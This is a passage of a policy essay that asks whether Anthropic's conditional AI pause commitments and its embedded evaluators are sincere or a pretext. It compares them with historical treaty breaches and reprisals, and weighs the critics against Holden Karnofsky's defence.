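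In both cases, the order of events in the accuser's own records shows that the accusation was an excuse. An AI company that resumed training because a rival had supposedly cheated would leave similar records, since it must prepare data, write code and reserve chips before a large run. An evaluator inside the company could check whether those preparations began before the accusation. Early preparation would not prove bad faith, though, because an honest company might keep a run ready in case a rival broke the pause, just as an honest government kept gas in storage.

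### Breaking a treaty in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972, banned countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but it had no inspections. Within about two years the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that formally administered the treaty, had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but worked on weapons using diseases such as plague and smallpox. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

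In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this account in 1980, but some American scientists found it plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British inspectors visited four of its sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, 20 years after the treaty.

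Some people in the programme thought they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, even though Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. A government that hides its work can easily assume its rival is doing the same, and its scientists may then sincerely see their own cheating as a response.

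The Soviet case is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on outside detection, because tens of thousands of people worked on the programme and it still took a defector to expose it. AI researchers change jobs and talk more freely than Soviet scientists could, but a secret AI project would need far fewer people.

Anthropic's critics do not generally accuse it of secretly breaking a pause, and until November 2026 it had not announced one it could break. It has promised to delay its next pretraining run until January, and the evaluators it began admitting in October could check whether it does.

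### The case against Anthropic

The complaint that Anthropic's conditions are empty began with the policy it adopted in February 2026. The company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind and replaced it with commitments that depend on its competitors. Critics objected to both the broken promise and the weakness of the new commitments.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it had to use it. But he argues that people had relied on the old promise, and that breaking it made later agreements between labs and governments harder. Anthropic's staff had encouraged that reliance. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, once scolded a critic for not reading the policy and said its conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees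 told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the company's early text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than made sense, and that this was poor judgement. Thomas also wrote that employees could read early discussion of a policy like the new one in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it. The board approved the change only shortly before the announcement, but in 2025 the company published a version of its policy that still contained the old promise while some of its staff were working on the replacement.

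Mowshowitz considers the new commitments to be statements of intent, because Anthropic has shown that it will change a commitment that becomes inconvenient. He expects the company to treat its rivals' carelessness as "a basically universal excuse to go forward". He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. The six-week delay announced in November probably doesn't meet that condition, since other research continued.

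In their analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors were careless. It now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Doubt about competitors' safeguards, which used to favour caution, therefore now favours carrying on. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

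Others suspected that Anthropic's June proposal for a verified pause was meant to help its share offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei's September essay, which appeared while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf asks why anyone should let the industry, least of all its leader, regulate itself. Amodei's argument gives some support to this suspicion. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that prospect is most attractive to a company that already has an advantage.

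A proposal to pause could help sell shares by making the company's products sound powerful and its managers responsible. But investors who thought the pause was likely would also expect slower growth and pay less for the shares. The proposal therefore works as advertising mainly if investors do not expect the condition to be met, which is what the critics allege.

The timing of Anthropic's training delay does not prove much. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the company raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever. Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days later. A company that cared only about selling shares had little reason to announce a delay, but the offering was already complete and six weeks was not a large sacrifice.

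The day before the offering, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse it of using safety to court investors, employees and the public, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, say that the Center led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center said only that it had "joined" the coalition.

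The signatories have little else in common. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the leaders of several groups that want to stop AI development, and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the temporary unilateral pause. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, they also include Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos and is known for wanting AI to advance faster. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing that the company should pause.

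Anthropic announced and defended the February rewrite in public, so the word "quietly" does not fit it. The word better describes the year in which staff discussed a replacement while outsiders still relied on the old text. The accusation of racing is hard to deny, because Amodei himself says his strategy works best if Anthropic leads.

### The defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He says he never expected them to cause a voluntary pause. He wanted companies to set safety targets they would be embarrassed to miss, and to try out practices that legislators could later require. The original proposal already let a company continue if its rivals would not slow down. Thomas agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent about this.

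Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made Anthropic's risk assessments less honest. If the company had judged a model dangerous enough to cross the next threshold, it might have had to stop training for years, because protecting a model from state-backed thieves would take that long. So its staff were under great pressure to conclude that no model had crossed it. Williams and Freund accept this argument. They criticized the rewrite at first, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

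Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone else that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections against biological misuse as a precaution. Nine months later, after a randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence either way. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped alone in this situation would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has written a private document about when one would be right.

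He also does not think the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, a conditional promise cannot work on them, since they would race whatever Anthropic did. He did not name those companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He was also describing early 2026, and in September several rival chief executives said they wanted to slow down, though none promised anything specific.

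Karnofsky's account partly supports the critics. He regarded the commitments that depend on competitors as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with little potential for good or harm, and did not expect them to solve the coordination problem. The commitments are therefore weak, but they are harder to call deceptive because Karnofsky, who led the work, acknowledged their limits when they appeared. Anyone who studies the policy can see that Anthropic need not stop when a careless rival is close behind, but people who have only heard that it will pause if others do may not realize this.

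A company that uses the collective-action argument also takes on a duty. If Anthropic cannot hold back because its rivals will not, it should be trying very hard to change what its rivals can do. Williams and Freund wrote in the spring that Anthropic had done less to get stronger regulation than its own argument required. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, puts it more strongly in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

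Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. He replied with a list of costly things that Anthropic had done for safety in the past year:

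- It supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It filtered biological questions aggressively and delayed the release of Mythos.
- It clashed with the Pentagon, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China.
- It gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these things cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thinks circumstances forced several of them. They also differ in how they bear on a pause. Strict biological filters show that the company will lose some sales for safety, but they do not make a joint slowdown easier. Supporting SB 53 does more, because the law also binds Anthropic's rivals. In his November essay, Amodei went further, calling for legislation on pacing and opposing a federal law that would broadly override the states.

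### Why a pretext is hard to spot

A sincere company and an insincere one can publish the same conditional promise, and they will behave the same way until rivals comply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that promising to pause if rivals do improves a company's reputation by an amount worth 1. An insincere company, which plans to break the promise, would lose 10 in embarrassment if the condition were met. If the chance of that is r, its average loss is 10r, so it benefits from making the promise whenever r is below 10 per cent. A sincere company would make the promise too, so the less likely the condition is to be met, the less anyone can learn from the promise about whether the company is sincere.

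Accepting a loss now can separate companies that would pause if their rivals did from those that only say so. Suppose that by opening its offices to evaluators, either kind of company loses 2 units, gains a better reputation worth 1, and raises the chance of a general pause by 10 percentage points. An insincere company that places no value on a pause would be worse off by 1. A sincere company that values a general pause at 30 would gain 3 from the better odds and 1 from its reputation, leaving it better off by 2, so it would admit the evaluators. This works only if the loss is larger than what a company gains apart from the pause. If customers trust the company more because of the evaluators and buy more from it, an insincere company might admit them too.

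The surest way to find out whether a condition is a pretext is for a rival to meet it. Gorbachev came close in 1985, when he offered to admit inspectors. The Americans still refused to stop nuclear testing, which showed that verification had not been their main objection.

### A test for cover

The rules on reprisals deal with a similar problem, since governments have long used an enemy's supposed breach as an excuse. These rules suggest several questions about any conditional promise. The first is whether the promiser stated its trigger in advance, much as reprisal law requires a warning. The second is whether someone else judges if the trigger has occurred. Reprisal law is weaker here, because a government judges its own case at the time and a court may review it years later. It also matters whether there is a limit on what the promiser may do after the trigger, and whether its restraint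 resumes once the rival complies. The last question is whether the promiser is giving something up now. The nearest legal equivalent is the duty to try protests and other peaceful means first.

The table applies these questions to a known pretext and to two of Anthropic's commitments: the row of Appendix A that applies when competitors have strong safety measures, and Amodei's September promise to admit embedded evaluators.

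| Question | Italy's gas in Ethiopia | Appendix A, competitors have strong safety measures | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger stated in advance? | No, Italy cited atrocities after using gas | Partly, since "strong" is open to interpretation | None needed, access has begun |
| Judged by someone else? | No | No, Anthropic decides | Partly, METR publishes its findings |
| Response limited? | No | Little, if the condition is not met | Not applicable, since it does not depend on rivals |
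| Restraint resumes? | No | Yes, if all close competitors become careful | Not applicable, since it is not a pause |
| Cost paid now? | No | No | Yes |

The commitment in Appendix A improves on Italy's example, mainly because Anthropic published it before anyone needed it. Its weakest point is who judges whether the condition holds. Anthropic could fix much of this weakness, without agreeing to pause alone, by leaving that decision to an evaluator with access to several labs, such as METR. It could also set a date by which it would ask for the decision.

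The evaluators are a more convincing sign of good faith. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they examine. But Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment of the company's research speed-up, published three weeks later, showed how much it could still keep from the public.

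Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. For Anthropic, $1 billion is a little over 1 per cent of what it raised in its share offering. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

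Letting evaluators in does not slow Anthropic down either. The company could cite their access as a reason to trust it while it kept racing. The evaluators would matter more if Anthropic had made a promise about its speed that they could check, such as the November delay.

Nobody can read a company's motives from these answers. An honest company that accepts Karnofsky's reasons for avoiding fixed commitments would fail several of the questions, and so would a cynical company that wants to keep its options open. The test shows how much room a promise leaves for abuse. A company that wants to be trusted can reduce that room, whatever its motives.

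The test also cannot detect secret work. The Soviet Union would have done well on most of the test in 1972, because it had signed a ban without any condition about its rivals. The clearest warning was that complaints of cheating went to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Some of the uncertainty would disappear if a rival tested whether Anthropic meant what it said. OpenAI's temporary halt in September was not such a test, because outsiders could not verify it and other frontier developers carried on. If all the other developers near the frontier admitted evaluators, stopped on an agreed date and asked Anthropic to join them, Anthropic would have to slow down or explain which part of its condition they had not met.
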